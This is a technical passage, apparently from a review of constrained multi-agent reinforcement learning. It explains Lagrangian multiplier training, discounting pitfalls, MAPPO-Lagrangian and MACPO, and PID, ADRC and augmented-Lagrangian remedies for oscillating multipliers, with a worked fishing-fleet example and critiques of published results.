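Even a cost on the state of the stock can miss a collapse if the algorithm discounts it. Suppose the stock is healthy until step 500 and stays below its minimum forever after. With a cost of 1 at every step from step 500 onward and γ = 0.99, the discounted total is

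0.99⁵⁰⁰ + 0.99⁵⁰¹ + … = 0.99⁵⁰⁰ / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.66

so a threshold of 1 permits a permanent collapse.

The threshold can look much stricter than it is. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a per-step threshold c into a discounted total of c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a discounted total of 1 corresponds to c = 0.01. This allows the stock to stay below the minimum permanently from step 459 if it was healthy until then, although a designer might read c = 0.01 as "below the minimum at most 1% of the time". Raising γ to 0.999 and the discounted total to 10 keeps c the same and only postpones the permitted collapse to step 4,603.

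Discounting also makes depletion more attractive, because the extra catch comes early and the damage comes late. In the fishing example, 20 tonnes a year forever is worth 20/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.7 this is about 67 tonnes, less than the 100 tonnes the fleet gets by emptying the ground in the first year. Discount factors this low are unusual when a step is a second or a minute, but a designer should check how much γ discounts rewards over the years that matter for the resource.

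One remedy is to avoid discounting. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) uses undiscounted averages over fixed-length episodes. In a 1,000-step episode, the collapse at step 500 would have an average cost of 0.5, 50 times the intended 0.01. However, a 400-step episode would end before the collapse, and agents can do damage in the last steps of any episode without seeing the consequences. Requiring the final stock to be at least as large as the initial one mostly solves this problem. Another option is to require a safety margin in every state, which is as strict at step 5,000 as at step 5.

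### EcoFair-CH-MARL

Alqithami (2026), in *EcoFair-CH-MARL*, combines a sustainability budget with a fairness penalty. The system controls a simulated fleet of 50 ships and 16 ports. A high-level policy periodically assigns routes, arrival times and emissions budgets, and lower-level policies control each ship's speed and its requests for berths. The fleet's total emissions over T steps must not exceed a cap B. The multiplier on emissions changes at every step:

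λ ← max(0, λ + η(eₜ − B/T))

Here eₜ is the fleet's emissions at step t and η is a step size proportional to 1/√(t + 1). With a cap of 100 over 50 steps, for example, λ rises at any step when the fleet emits more than 2 and otherwise falls until it reaches zero. The method subtracts λeₜ from each ship's reward. The paper also describes caps over shorter windows and similar penalties for exceeding a port's capacity.

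Under the paper's bound on violations, the sum of the expected excesses over B/T grows no faster than √T. Over longer runs, the fleet therefore gets closer to its target on average, but its total excess may grow. If the sum is at most C√T for some constant C, going from 100 steps to 10,000 raises the permitted total from 10C to 100C and lowers the permitted average per step from 0.1C to 0.01C. This bound is weaker than the "hard" cap in the problem statement, and without a value for C it does not limit emissions in any particular 50-step episode.

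The bound also assumes that the possible policies form a convex set and that expected emissions are a convex function of the policy. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. The bound applies to an average of the policies from training, not to the final policy the fleet would use.

Unfairness is penalized with a scheduled weight, β. The penalty is on either the Gini coefficient of the ships' costs or how far the ratio of the smallest to the largest cost falls below 1. β starts low so that the agents don't settle early on trivial equality, then rises to a preset maximum, either steadily or only while unfairness exceeds a target. Unlike a multiplier, β never falls when the ships do better than the target, and it stops rising at the maximum even if they still miss the target.

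Alqithami trained the system with three general-purpose learning algorithms (PPO, MAPPO and QMIX) and compared it with the fairness methods SOTO and FEN. Returns are negative because they represent costs.

| Method | Gini | Smallest ÷ largest cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoFair with PPO | 0.124 | 0.624 | −989 |
| EcoFair with MAPPO | 0.139 | 0.639 | −1,190 |
| EcoFair with QMIX | 0.000 | 1.000 | −1,623 |
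| SOTO | 0.225 | 0.320 | −1,055 |
| FEN | 0.292 | 0.476 | −533 |

In the abstract, Alqithami claims up to 15% lower emissions and 12% higher throughput, but the results contain no data on either. The emissions column is empty, which Alqithami attributes to missing logs. There is therefore no evidence that the fleet stayed within its cap, or that the multiplier did better than a fixed penalty on emissions would have.

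The fairness results are weak too. The Gini coefficient was 0.10 lower with PPO than with SOTO, but the standard deviations between runs were 0.143 and 0.126, and the experiments used only three random seeds. With QMIX, all ships had equal costs but the fleet had the worst return of any algorithm, which looks like levelling down. Alqithami also suspects that this result is degenerate. FEN had the highest Gini coefficient, but its costs were only a little over half of those with PPO, so even its worst-off ships may have had lower costs.

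### Commons games

Researchers also study sustainability in games about a shared resource, which usually set no threshold. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), by Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, models independent, self-interested learners who each benefit from taking more of a resource. If they take too much for too long, they exhaust it for everyone. In Harvest, a well-known game of this type, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and a stripped patch stays bare. In a related game, Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a polluted river, which earns them no direct reward.

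Dong and colleagues tested their federations on both games, with three and five agents. Of the methods they plotted for these games, theirs achieved the highest total returns and spread rewards about as evenly as mandatory membership did. They did not report the state of the resource. A high total in Harvest suggests restraint, because agents that strip the patches early have little to collect later, but it doesn't show whether anything is left at the end of the episode.

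Another common score is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, which is low if they exhaust the resource early. In the fishing example, catching 20 tonnes every year for ten years scores 5.5, and emptying the ground in the first year scores 1. But a fleet that waits for nine years and then catches everything scores 10, the highest possible value. A more informative test of constraints would set a minimum stock in Harvest and report how often, and by how much, the agents reduce the stock below it.

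### Checking that the requirements fit together

Slater's condition requires a single policy that satisfies every requirement with some margin. Such a policy may not exist even if each requirement can be met alone, because the requirements may conflict.

For example, suppose two boat owners each catch 20 tonnes a year unless the port authority orders them to stop earlier. The authority sets three thresholds:

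- Sustainability: the total catch is at most 20 tonnes a year.
- Fairness: each owner catches at least 8 tonnes.
- Autonomy: the authority gives at most one order a year.

The authority can meet any two of these thresholds in the same year, but not all three. One order can keep one boat in harbour all year, which limits the total catch to 20 tonnes but leaves that boat's owner with nothing. Two orders can limit each owner to 10 tonnes, which is fair and sustainable but restricts both owners. With no orders, both owners are free and catch the same amount, but the total is 40 tonnes. A single order cannot meet all three thresholds because it leaves the other owner free to catch the whole 20 tonnes.

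But if the thresholds apply to averages over many years, the authority can toss a coin each year to decide which boat stays in harbour. Each owner then catches 10 tonnes a year on average, the total is 20, and there is one order a year. This policy meets every threshold but leaves no margin on the total catch or the number of orders. No policy that meets the thresholds can leave a margin on either, since each order reduces the catch by at most 20 tonnes. If the limit on orders rises to 1.2 a year, the authority can keep both boats in harbour in one year out of ten and one boat, still chosen by coin toss, in the other nine. On average, it then gives 1.1 orders a year and each owner catches 9 tonnes, which leaves a margin on all three constraints.

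In larger problems, a designer can look for a policy that meets every constraint before training for reward. The designer first expresses the slack in each constraint as a share of its threshold, so that tonnes and orders are comparable, and then trains the agents to maximise the smallest slack. If a single controller makes all the decisions, a max-min method like the one by Park and colleagues can do this. If the smallest slack is clearly positive, the requirements are compatible. A negative value is less conclusive, because the agents may have failed to find a policy that exists. For one controller and a small, known model, a linear programme can determine whether such a policy exists. Without either check, the first sign of a conflict may be a multiplier that keeps growing during training.

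The check also has to use the constraints in their final form. The coin toss satisfies a constraint on average catches, but it would violate one that guarantees each owner at least 8 tonnes every year.

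## Training with multipliers, step by step

A multiplier method alternates between two steps. It improves the agents' policies using the current multiplier on each cost, then adjusts each multiplier according to how much of that cost the agents incurred.

### The training loop

For a single cost, the loop looks like this:

1. Set the threshold d, rescale the cost to a convenient unit, and choose a starting multiplier λ (often 0) and a step size η.
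2. Run a batch of episodes with the current policies and record the rewards and costs.
3. Estimate two "advantages" for each action taken. The reward advantage Aᵣ is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy's average in that state, and the cost advantage A꜀ is the same for cost.
4. Change the policies so that actions with a high Aᵣ − λA꜀ become more likely.
5. Estimate C, the average total cost of an episode in the batch.
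6. Take a dual step, λ ← [λ + η(C − d)]₊, where the brackets mean that a negative result becomes 0.
7. Go back to step 2, until the cost and the multiplier settle.

Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 2. At λ = 1 the combined advantage is 1, so training makes the action more likely. At λ = 2 it is −1, and training makes the action less likely.

The advantages come from critics, networks that estimate how much reward or cost will follow from a given state. With separate critics for reward and cost, a new λ only changes how the algorithm combines their estimates. A single critic trained on the penalised reward r − λc would go out of date with every dual step, even if the policies stayed the same. Separate critics can also discount reward and cost differently. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) discounts the agents' reward but not the shared cost,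 so a late violation counts as much as an early one.

The scaling in step 1 matters because it affects how fast the multiplier moves in step 6. If a designer records fish in kilograms instead of tonnes, the excess C − d becomes 1,000 times as large, while the right multiplier becomes 1,000 times as small. With the same η, the multiplier then moves a million times as fast relative to its right value. Dividing the cost and the threshold by d avoids the problem, as long as d is not zero.

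### The fleet finds its price

In the fishing example, the fleet's best effort at a given price is 1 − 0.4λ, which depletes the stock by 4 − 1.6λ. The threshold is 2. With η = 0.25, the dual step is

λ ← λ + 0.25(4 − 1.6λ − 2) = 0.6λ + 0.5

Starting from λ = 0 and assuming that the fleet finds its best effort in every round, training goes as follows:

| Round | λ | Effort | Depletion |
|---|---|---|---|
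| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 2.43 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 0.56 | 2.26 |
| 6 | 1.15 | 0.54 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 0.51 | 2.02 |

Each dual step removes 40% of the remaining distance to the right multiplier, 1.25, which the designer didn't need to know in advance. However, the fleet exceeds the threshold in every round, though only slightly towards the end. If violations during training do real harm, it is better to start with a high multiplier. From λ = 2, the multiplier falls to 1.7, 1.52 and so on towards 1.25, and depletion rises towards 2 without passing it. The fleet then gives up some earnings while it trains.

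A fixed penalty is the same algorithm with η = 0. A fleet that starts at λ = 1 then keeps that value, and depletion stays at 2.4 throughout training. A researcher can therefore compare the two forms in an experiment by switching off the dual step and leaving the rest of the code unchanged.

### Why multipliers should move slowly

The table assumes that the fleet adapts fully to each multiplier before the next dual step. Real agents improve a little at a time, so the cost measured in step 5 partly reflects earlier multipliers. Suppose the fleet moves only a tenth of the way towards its best effort level in each round. With η still at 0.25, the multiplier rises to almost 2.8 before falling, as the fleet is slow to catch up. Effort later drops to about 0.28, far below the 0.5 that the threshold allows. With η = 0.025, the multiplier overshoots 1.25 by only about 2%, but it takes some fifty rounds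 to get there.

Paternain and colleagues analyse the ideal version, in which a learning algorithm comes close to the best policy for the current multipliers before each dual step. If it always gets within δ of the best value of the Lagrangian, the number of dual steps needed is at most

K ≤ (λ₀ − λ*)² / 2ηε

where λ₀ is the starting multiplier, λ* is the right one and ε is the accuracy the designer wants. After that, the upper bound g(λ) is within ηB/2 + δ + ε of its target, where B is the square of the largest possible excess. (With neural networks, there is a further error from the limited range of policies.) A smaller η therefore takes more steps but ends closer. For the fleet, with η = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, the formula allows up to 31 steps and promises an error of at most 0.6. The fleet actually gets within 0.06 after three steps, so the formula is very cautious here.

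Training the agents almost to completion before every dual step usually takes too much computation. Paternain and colleagues note that practical algorithms update policies and multipliers together, with the policies on a faster timescale, and that their convergence proofs treat the multiplier as constant while the policy learns. They compared the two approaches in a small grid world where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the best path exactly before each dual step, the measured duality gap fell almost to zero. With a single policy update per dual step, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge.

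The choice of optimiser for the dual step can matter as much as the step's speed. Zheng and colleagues trained variants of their method with plain dual steps and with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step according to the size of recent ones. In a navigation task where four agents had to stay within communication range, one variant kept the agents connected throughout 90% of episodes with plain steps and only 12% with Adam. In a traffic task, another variant almost never broke its limit with plain steps, but with Adam it behaved as if it had no constraint. In a third task, the choice made little difference. The paper does not explain these results. Adam makes the step depend much less on how large the violation is, so the multipliers may have risen too slowly.

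### Room to spare

Slater's condition requires some policy to satisfy every constraint with slack, and this slack limits how high the right multiplier can be. Take any policy that earns J₀ and stays below the threshold by a margin s. At multiplier λ, its Lagrangian value is J₀ + λs, which cannot exceed g(λ), the highest value that any policy reaches. At the right multiplier, g is at its lowest, so it is no higher than g(0), the best return without any constraint. It follows that

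λ* ≤ (best unconstrained return − J₀) / s

At an effort of 0.25, the fleet earns about 2.19 and leaves a margin of 1. Since the fleet can earn at most 5, the right multiplier is at most (5 − 2.19)/1 = 2.81. With several constraints, the same bound applies to the sum of the multipliers if all costs are in comparable units and s is the smallest margin.

Without slack, the right multiplier may not exist. Suppose depletion were 4x² and the threshold were 0, so the fleet would have to stay in harbour. For any multiplier λ, the fleet's best effort is 5/(5 + 4λ). This shrinks as λ rises but never reaches zero, so the multiplier grows forever.

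Many implementations cap λ to keep the penalty from outweighing the reward. Zheng and colleagues describe their cap as a practical choice, not part of the exact solution. If a multiplier stays at its cap, the constraint becomes a fixed penalty. The bound above is a reasonable starting point for choosing the cap, since any value above 2.81 is high enough for the fleet. A multiplier that is at its cap when training ends, as one was in Palit and colleagues' lending simulation, suggests that the agents are still missing the threshold or that the cap is too low.

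For several constraints, each cost gets its own critic, threshold and multiplier, and step 4 uses

A = Aᵣ − λ₁A₁ − λ₂A₂ − …

The multipliers affect one another through the policies. If a lower total catch also makes the owners' shares more equal, raising the depletion multiplier may push the fairness multiplier down to zero. A large sum of multipliers also makes the combined advantages large, which can make policy updates too big. Zheng and colleagues therefore rescale the combined advantages in each batch before updating the policies.

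### MAPPO-Lagrangian

When several agents update at once, each can make a change that would help on its own but does harm when combined with the others' changes. Suppose two boats are in harbour. One boat at sea earns 5, but two get in each other's way and earn 2 in total. With the other in harbour, each boat would add 5 by going out, so if both update at once, both go out. If they update in turn, the first goes out. The second would then lower the total from 5 to 2 by joining it, so it stays in harbour.

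*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) presents two algorithms in which agents update their policies one at a time. The agents share a reward, but each has its own costs and thresholds and draws its actions independently. In every round, the agents update in a random order, and each takes into account the new policies of those before it. This works because the advantage of a joint action is always the sum of the advantages that the agents add one after another. For example, if the first of two agents adds 5 and the second adds −3, the joint advantage is 2.

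The simpler of the two algorithms, MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses essentially the loop above. Each agent combines its reward advantage with its cost advantages and makes a "clipped" update. If the clipping limit is 0.2, an agent gains nothing by raising an action's probability by more than a fifth in one round, say from 0.5 to above 0.6. Clipping keeps the policies from changing much in response to one batch of data.

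According to Zheng and colleagues, the version of MAPPO-Lagrangian they tested resets the multipliers at the start of each agent's update phase, so the effect of past violations does not accumulate. If the fleet's multiplier restarted from zero every round and took one step with η = 0.25, it would settle at about 0.36, with depletion at 3.4. More or larger steps per round would reduce the excess depletion, but the multiplier would stay above zero only if some violation remained.

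### MACPO's trust-region step

The second algorithm, MACPO, has no price that carries over from round to round. Each agent instead solves a small constrained problem in every update:

- maximise the predicted gain in reward,
- keep the predicted cost within its threshold,
- and stay within a "trust region", a limit on the average difference between the new policy and the old one.

To make this problem solvable, MACPO approximates reward and cost as linear near the current policy. It then tries the resulting step and shortens it if it fails the checks. If no step within the trust region can satisfy the cost limit, the agent uses that round only to reduce the cost.

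Suppose the trust region lets the fleet change its effort by at most 0.1 per round. From full effort, the fleet cannot reach the threshold in one step, so it cuts effort to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and then 0.5. It stops there because any increase would break the limit and any further cut would lose earnings. A fleet that started in harbour would raise its effort to 0.5 and stop there, without ever exceeding the threshold. A multiplier that starts at zero does not prevent the fleet from exceeding the threshold, because it rises only after a violation.

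Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the algorithm never lowers the reward and satisfies every constraint in every round. (The agents must start from policies that satisfy the constraints, and the constraints apply to expected costs.) The proof uses an upper bound on the new cost, which is the predicted cost plus ν times the total change in the agents' policies, where

ν = 4γ × (largest cost advantage) / (1 − γ)²

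If γ is 0.99 and the largest advantage is 1, ν is 39,600. To keep the error below 0.1, the total policy change in each round, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, would have to stay below 0.0000025. Training would then be impractically slow, so the algorithm used in practice has a larger trust region and loses the guarantee.

In experiments on simulated robots whose body parts were controlled by different agents, Gu and colleagues found that both algorithms quickly brought costs to almost zero, even from unsafe starting policies. MACPO reduced costs more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. The unconstrained algorithms in the comparison heavily violated the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian also needs less computation, because MACPO requires information about how each pair of a network's parameters jointly affects the policy. *A Review of Safe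 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise describes MAPPO-Lagrangian as faster and easier to implement, but says it does not guarantee hard constraints.

Zheng and colleagues' more recent tests are less favourable to both. In the first task, three agents push a package around an obstacle without letting the two touch. The second is the navigation task. In the third, six regions of a city control how much traffic enters a crowded centre. The table gives averages over six training runs, with ordinary MAPPO as the unconstrained reference.

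| Task and measure | MAPPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package: episodes without a violation | 10% | 33% | 9% |
| Package: goal reached | 76% | 34% | 0% |
| Navigation: episodes without a violation | 1% | 57% | 31% |
| Navigation: goal reached | 51% | 53% | 12% |
| Traffic: time above the limit (MAPPO = 1) | 1 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Traffic: completed trips (MAPPO = 1) | 1 | 0.425 | 0.476 |

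On the package task, MACPO never reached the goal and touched the obstacle about as often as agents trained without constraints. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because it counts an episode as a failure after a single violation, while both algorithms limit violations only on average. In addition, the developers of a competing method ran these baselines. Still, the results give little reason to expect that MACPO's stricter theory makes agents follow constraints more closely in practice.

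### Prices that change during an episode

The dual step usually happens after a batch of episodes. If agents have a budget to use over one long episode, the multiplier could instead change during the episode as they use it. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* compares the two options on a simulated mobile network with three base stations and 20 users. Each base station may be active in at most 60% of 10,000 time slots, and each user may switch stations in at most 1.5% of them. The objective is a fairness score that falls sharply if a user goes without service for long.

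The two update rules are:

- Multipliers: after each training episode, λ ← [λ + (β/√K)(average use per slot − allowance per slot)]₊, where K is the number of training episodes and β sets the step size. The price stays constant within an episode.
- Virtual queues: after each slot, Z ← [Z + use in this slot − allowance per slot]₊. The price is Z, and it returns to zero at the start of every episode.

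A virtual queue is a running tally of overuse. If an active slot uses 1 unit of energy and the allowance is 0.6 per slot, the tally rises by 0.4 in each active slot and falls by 0.6 in each idle one, but never below zero.

The paper proves that the average violation over K training episodes is at most λₘₐₓ/(β√K), where λₘₐₓ is a ceiling on the multipliers that follows from Slater's condition. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore halves the bound. The fishing example illustrates the argument. Each dual step adds 0.25 times the excess to λ, and λ rises from 0 to 1.25, so the excesses of all rounds (2, 1.2, 0.72 and so on) can add up to only 1.25/0.25 = 5. Over 100 rounds, the average excess is therefore at most 0.05. The bound applies to the average over training, not to the final policy, and it does not limit how fast agents use up a budget within an episode. The proof also ignores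 random noise in measured costs.

Virtual queues address the pace of spending, but their price takes time to build up. If being active is worth 100 to a base station that looks only at the current slot, its tally takes 250 active slots to reach that price. A trained policy can slow its spending earlier because it observes the tally. But when the budget is tight or the episode is short, the price may still rise too late. The paper's remedy is to multiply the energy price by a constant. The table shows the share of slots in which no base station was active, for otherwise similar methods.

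| Setting | Multipliers | Queues | Queues, energy price × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 9.0% | 5.3% |
| Energy budget of 50% instead of 60% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 2,000 slots instead of 10,000 | 5.4% | 16.4% | 8.3% |

In the default setting, the queue method's fairness score was slightly better than the multiplier method's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was significant with the higher energy price. The queues needed only 10 training episodes, compared with 70 for the multipliers (100 in the short setting). Finding a good scale for the queue price takes extra runs, but the four scales tried in the default setting add up to only 40 episodes. The multipliers also needed tuning, with separate step sizes for energy and switching. The paper recommends multipliers for short episodes in which interruptions are costly, because the learned price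 applies from the first slot.

Neither rule kept the agents within their budgets in individual episodes. The reported results all use a filter that removes any action that would exceed a budget. Without it, at least 96% of episodes broke some budget under every learned method. This figure may overstate the problem, because an episode counts if it breaks any one of the 23 budgets. If violations were independent, a 13% chance of breaking each budget would be enough to produce it. A designer whose budgets must hold every time would still need the filter.

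## Oscillating and runaway multipliers

A step size of 0.25 brought the fishing fleet smoothly to its threshold of 2. With a step size of η = 1.25, the dual step becomes

λ ← λ + 1.25(4 − 1.6λ − 2) = 2.5 − λ

The multiplier starts at 0, jumps to 2.5, drops back to 0 and repeats this cycle forever. The fleet fishes at full effort in one round and stays in harbour in the next. Its average depletion is exactly 2, which meets the threshold, but every second policy depletes the stock by 4. Average earnings are 2.5, compared with 3.75 for a steady effort of 0.5.

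### Why the dual step overshoots

Each dual step multiplies the distance between λ and its correct value by 1 − 1.6η. The fleet therefore settles at the threshold without overshooting if η is at most 0.625, and with shrinking swings if η is between 0.625 and 1.25. If η is 1.25 or more, it never settles. The 1.6 measures how strongly depletion responds to λ, and a designer does not know this number in advance.

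A small step size can still cause overshooting if the agents learn slowly. As long as the multiplier stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the threshold, even if the cost is already falling fast. This is why effort fell to 0.28 even with η = 0.25 in the slow fleet, which moves only a tenth of the way towards its best effort each round.

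Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that engineers know this behaviour as integral control, in which a controller responds to accumulated error. The cost and the multiplier rise and fall in waves a quarter of a cycle apart, and the researchers saw this pattern throughout the training of a simulated robot. Their analysis builds on work by Platt and Barr from 1988 and treats the policy like a weight on a spring. If the fleet continuously adjusts its effort x along the slope of the Lagrangian, while λ changes at the rate α(4x − 2), then

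acceleration of x = −10 × (speed of x) − 16α(x − 0.5)

The last term acts as a spring, pulling effort towards 0.5. The term before it acts as friction and comes from the curve in the fleet's earnings. If the fleet can only go out and earn 5 or stay in harbour, its expected earnings are linear in the probability of a trip, so there is no friction and that probability swings around 0.5 forever. Problems with ties between policies are therefore especially prone to oscillation.

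Randomness seems to make the swings worse. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of test environments for safe learning, the swings were most pronounced in highly random navigation tasks. Smaller dual steps reduce the swings, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy violates its constraints if the multiplier reacts too slowly.

### Convergence of the average and of the last policy

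Many guarantees for multiplier methods apply to the average over training, but a designer usually deploys one policy. The designer could reproduce the average by storing every policy and drawing one at random for each season. The alternating fleet would then deplete the stock by 4 in half the seasons.

Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this problem "error cancellation" in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers*. Their example is an agent with a danger zone on either side. If its policies alternately veer left and right, their mixture can look safe on average even though each one enters a danger zone.

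Their remedy replaces the excess C − d with max(0, C − d), so that slack under one policy cannot offset a violation under another. The alternating fleet then has an average excess of 1 instead of 0. Because these excesses are never negative, they can average close to zero only if most of them are small. This turns the method into a violation penalty with a multiplier that never falls. In the fishing example, the fleet starts at full effort, the multiplier rises to 2.5, and the fleet then stays at an effort of 0.5, since any violation weight above 1.25 keeps it there.

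Sengupta and colleagues prove that at least one policy from training comes close to the best achievable value of the revised Lagrangian. The possible shortfall includes the amount by which the mixture's value exceeds the average value of its policies. The theorem does not bound this amount, which is large when violations cancel out. A policy with a good Lagrangian value may still violate its constraints, because extra reward can make up for a violation. The researchers suggest using a separate bound on the average violation to check the constraints.

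One study tested the ordinary dual step in a warehouse simulator calibrated with real operational data. A central learner chose which containers to empty and whether people or robots should do the work. It aimed to maximize the number emptied per hour under four constraints, including capacity limits for the human and robot stations. The multipliers oscillated, but training consistently produced single policies that met all four constraints across 20 random seeds. One of these policies emptied 20.5 containers per hour, compared with 9.1 for a hand-written rule that also met the constraints.

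It is therefore practical to save the policy from every round, discard those that break a constraint, and keep the best of the rest. The designer should test the chosen policy again in new episodes, because the best of many noisy results usually looks better than it is. Another option is to average the multipliers instead of the policies. The fleet's multiplier swings between 0 and 2.5 and averages 1.25, and training with a fixed penalty weight of 1.25 gives the right effort. This method fails when several policies score equally well at the right penalty weight.

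### Proportional and derivative control

Stooke and colleagues reduce the swings by adding two terms to the multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_I × sum of all excesses + K_P × latest excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

This is essentially the ordinary dual step when K_P and K_D are zero. The proportional term, K_P, shrinks as soon as the cost starts to fall. In the spring equation, a proportional term of strength β raises the friction from 10 to 10 + 16β, or from 0 to 16β for the fleet without curved earnings. The derivative term, K_D, responds to the trend in the cost, so it acts before the cost reaches the threshold. Stooke and colleagues caution that this term may cause instability. It also picks up noise because it depends on the difference between two noisy measurements.

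The right values of K_P and K_I depend on how fast the agents learn. For the slow fleet, adding K_P = 1 to K_I = 0.25 raises the lowest effort from 0.28 to about 0.45 and brings depletion under the threshold two rounds earlier. With the same values, a fleet that adapts fully in every round never converges, although it did with the plain dual step. Its first excess of 2 produces a multiplier of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which sends it into harbour. The next excess of −2 returns the multiplier to 0, so the fleet keeps alternating between fishing and staying in harbour.

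In the *Safety-Gymnasium* tests, an algorithm with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control was strongly unsafe less often than its plain counterpart. However, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2025 study by Spoor and colleagues for the claim that PID control often does no better than the plain dual step.

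### A moving target

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow another technique from engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). They replace the fixed threshold with a target r that starts at the current cost and slides smoothly down to d. They also estimate how much the cost is changing for reasons other than the multiplier, and adjust the multiplier to cancel that change. If e is the current cost minus r, the update is

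λ = (k_p + ωk_d)e + (k_d + ω)(rate of change of e) + ωk_p(sum of past e) − (acceleration of r)

where k_p and k_d are gains and ω sets how fast the estimate adapts. With a constant target, the last term disappears and the rest is a PID controller. The disturbance estimate therefore amounts to a particular way of choosing the three PID gains, and the moving target is the main addition. In one comparison, removing the moving target raised the share of training with a cost above the limit from 33% to 65%, while PID control had 79%. The moving target does deliberately tolerate violations early in training.

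The main tests used four learning algorithms and five random seeds. For a simulated racing car, ADRC reduced the violation rate from 72% under PID control to 47% with one algorithm, and from 49% to 34% with another. It hardly helped with the other two, and about 70% of training remained above the limit.

Mingxu Zhang and colleagues also argue that their method is much less sensitive to its settings than PID control is. They varied the derivative gain k_d on the racing task:

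| Method | Violation rate | Average size of violation |
|---|---|---|
| ADRC, k_d = 1 | 28.6% | 6.17 |
| ADRC, k_d = 0.1 | 38.3% | 9.12 |
| ADRC, k_d = 0.01 | 39.1% | 5.75 |
| PID | 44.6% | 7.04 |
| Plain multiplier | 87.3% | 37.36 |

They say that every tested value significantly outperforms PID control, but violations were larger with k_d = 0.1. The table also gives no margins of error, and in the same algorithm's main test, standard deviations between runs were 8 to 23 percentage points. The other gain, k_p, mattered more. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate from 20% to 70%, so the method still needs tuning.

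### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty to the ordinary multiplier term. For the fleet, the objective becomes

10x − 5x² − λ(4x − 2) − (ρ/2)(4x − 2)²

and the dual step uses ρ as its step size. The quadratic penalty takes effect immediately, while the multiplier is still catching up. With ρ = 1.25, the fleet's depletion is 2.67, 2.22, 2.07 and 2.02 in the first four rounds. The same step size made the plain method alternate forever. With the quadratic penalty alone, depletion would remain at 2.67.

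Jiaming Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to constraints that must hold in every state, each of which needs its own multiplier. A neural network supplies the multipliers, which makes oscillation worse. Raising the multiplier for a dangerous state also tends to raise the multipliers for safe states nearby. When the policy starts visiting other states, the network may lose multipliers that are still needed. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) likewise found that multiplier methods were sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, especially when a network predicted the multipliers.

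The new method trains the network to match a target for each state,

target = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

where F(s) measures the violations expected from state s onwards. It raises ρ by 1% whenever violations are too large, up to a cap of 5. In eight simulated tasks with five seeds each, this gave steadier training and a better balance of reward and safety than an ordinary multiplier network. Replacing the targets with ordinary dual steps brought back more of the oscillation. PID control and an earlier augmented method also reduced the swings, but often at the expense of reward.

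The convergence proof assumes that reward is concave and cost convex in the policy, which the researchers describe as necessary for their argument. In the experiments, they relaxed the strict constraint by allowing F(s) to reach 0.1 by default.

### Structural Dual Adaptation

In the methods so far, the multiplier depends on a sum of past violations. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute it afresh from each batch of episodes. Simply minimising the Lagrangian over λ would not work. For a policy with average cost c, the term λ(d − c) is a straight line in λ, so the best multiplier is 0 if c is below d and the highest permitted value if c is above it. Their method instead minimises

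τ log(average of e^((R − λC)/τ)) + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

where R and C are the reward and cost of a single episode, and τ and β are settings. The first term gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. If m is the average cost with these weights, the solution, unless it is 0 or the cap, is

λ = β(c + m − d)

When all episodes have the same cost, m equals c, so the penalty starts once the cost exceeds half the threshold.

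The method needs no step size, but β has to be set correctly. Yu and colleagues show that the method finds the exact solution if β equals the right multiplier divided by m, and the designer knows neither in advance. For the fleet, the right β is 1.25/2 = 0.625. With their default of 0.1, depletion would settle at about 3.3. With 0.625, the slow fleet settles at the right effort, but a fleet that adapts fully in every round alternates between multipliers of 0 and 3.75. The constrained quantities in their experiments were larger, with a limit of 25 in the robot tasks, so a β of 0.1 produced a substantial multiplier.

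For a simulated four-legged robot, the share of training updates above the limit fell from 38.7% with a plain multiplier to 6.7% with a method that starts the penalty early. That method's multiplier moved more than ten times as much per update, so a smooth multiplier is not necessarily a sign of good control. Starting the penalty early accounts for much of the improvement. A version that started it at the full threshold was over the limit in 52.9% of updates, compared with 24.8% for one that started it at half the threshold. A plain multiplier with a stricter threshold might achieve some of the same benefit.

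### What other learning agents add

The evidence for all these remedies comes from single learners, including the warehouse's central learner. A multiplier that works well for one agent can become unstable with several. Suppose five identical fleets share a multiplier and a total threshold of 10. Each fleet responds to the multiplier as before, so the total excess is five times as large, and a step size of 0.25 now has the same effect as 1.25 did for a single fleet. All five fleets alternate between full effort and staying in harbour. Dividing the excess by the number of fleets restores the original behaviour.

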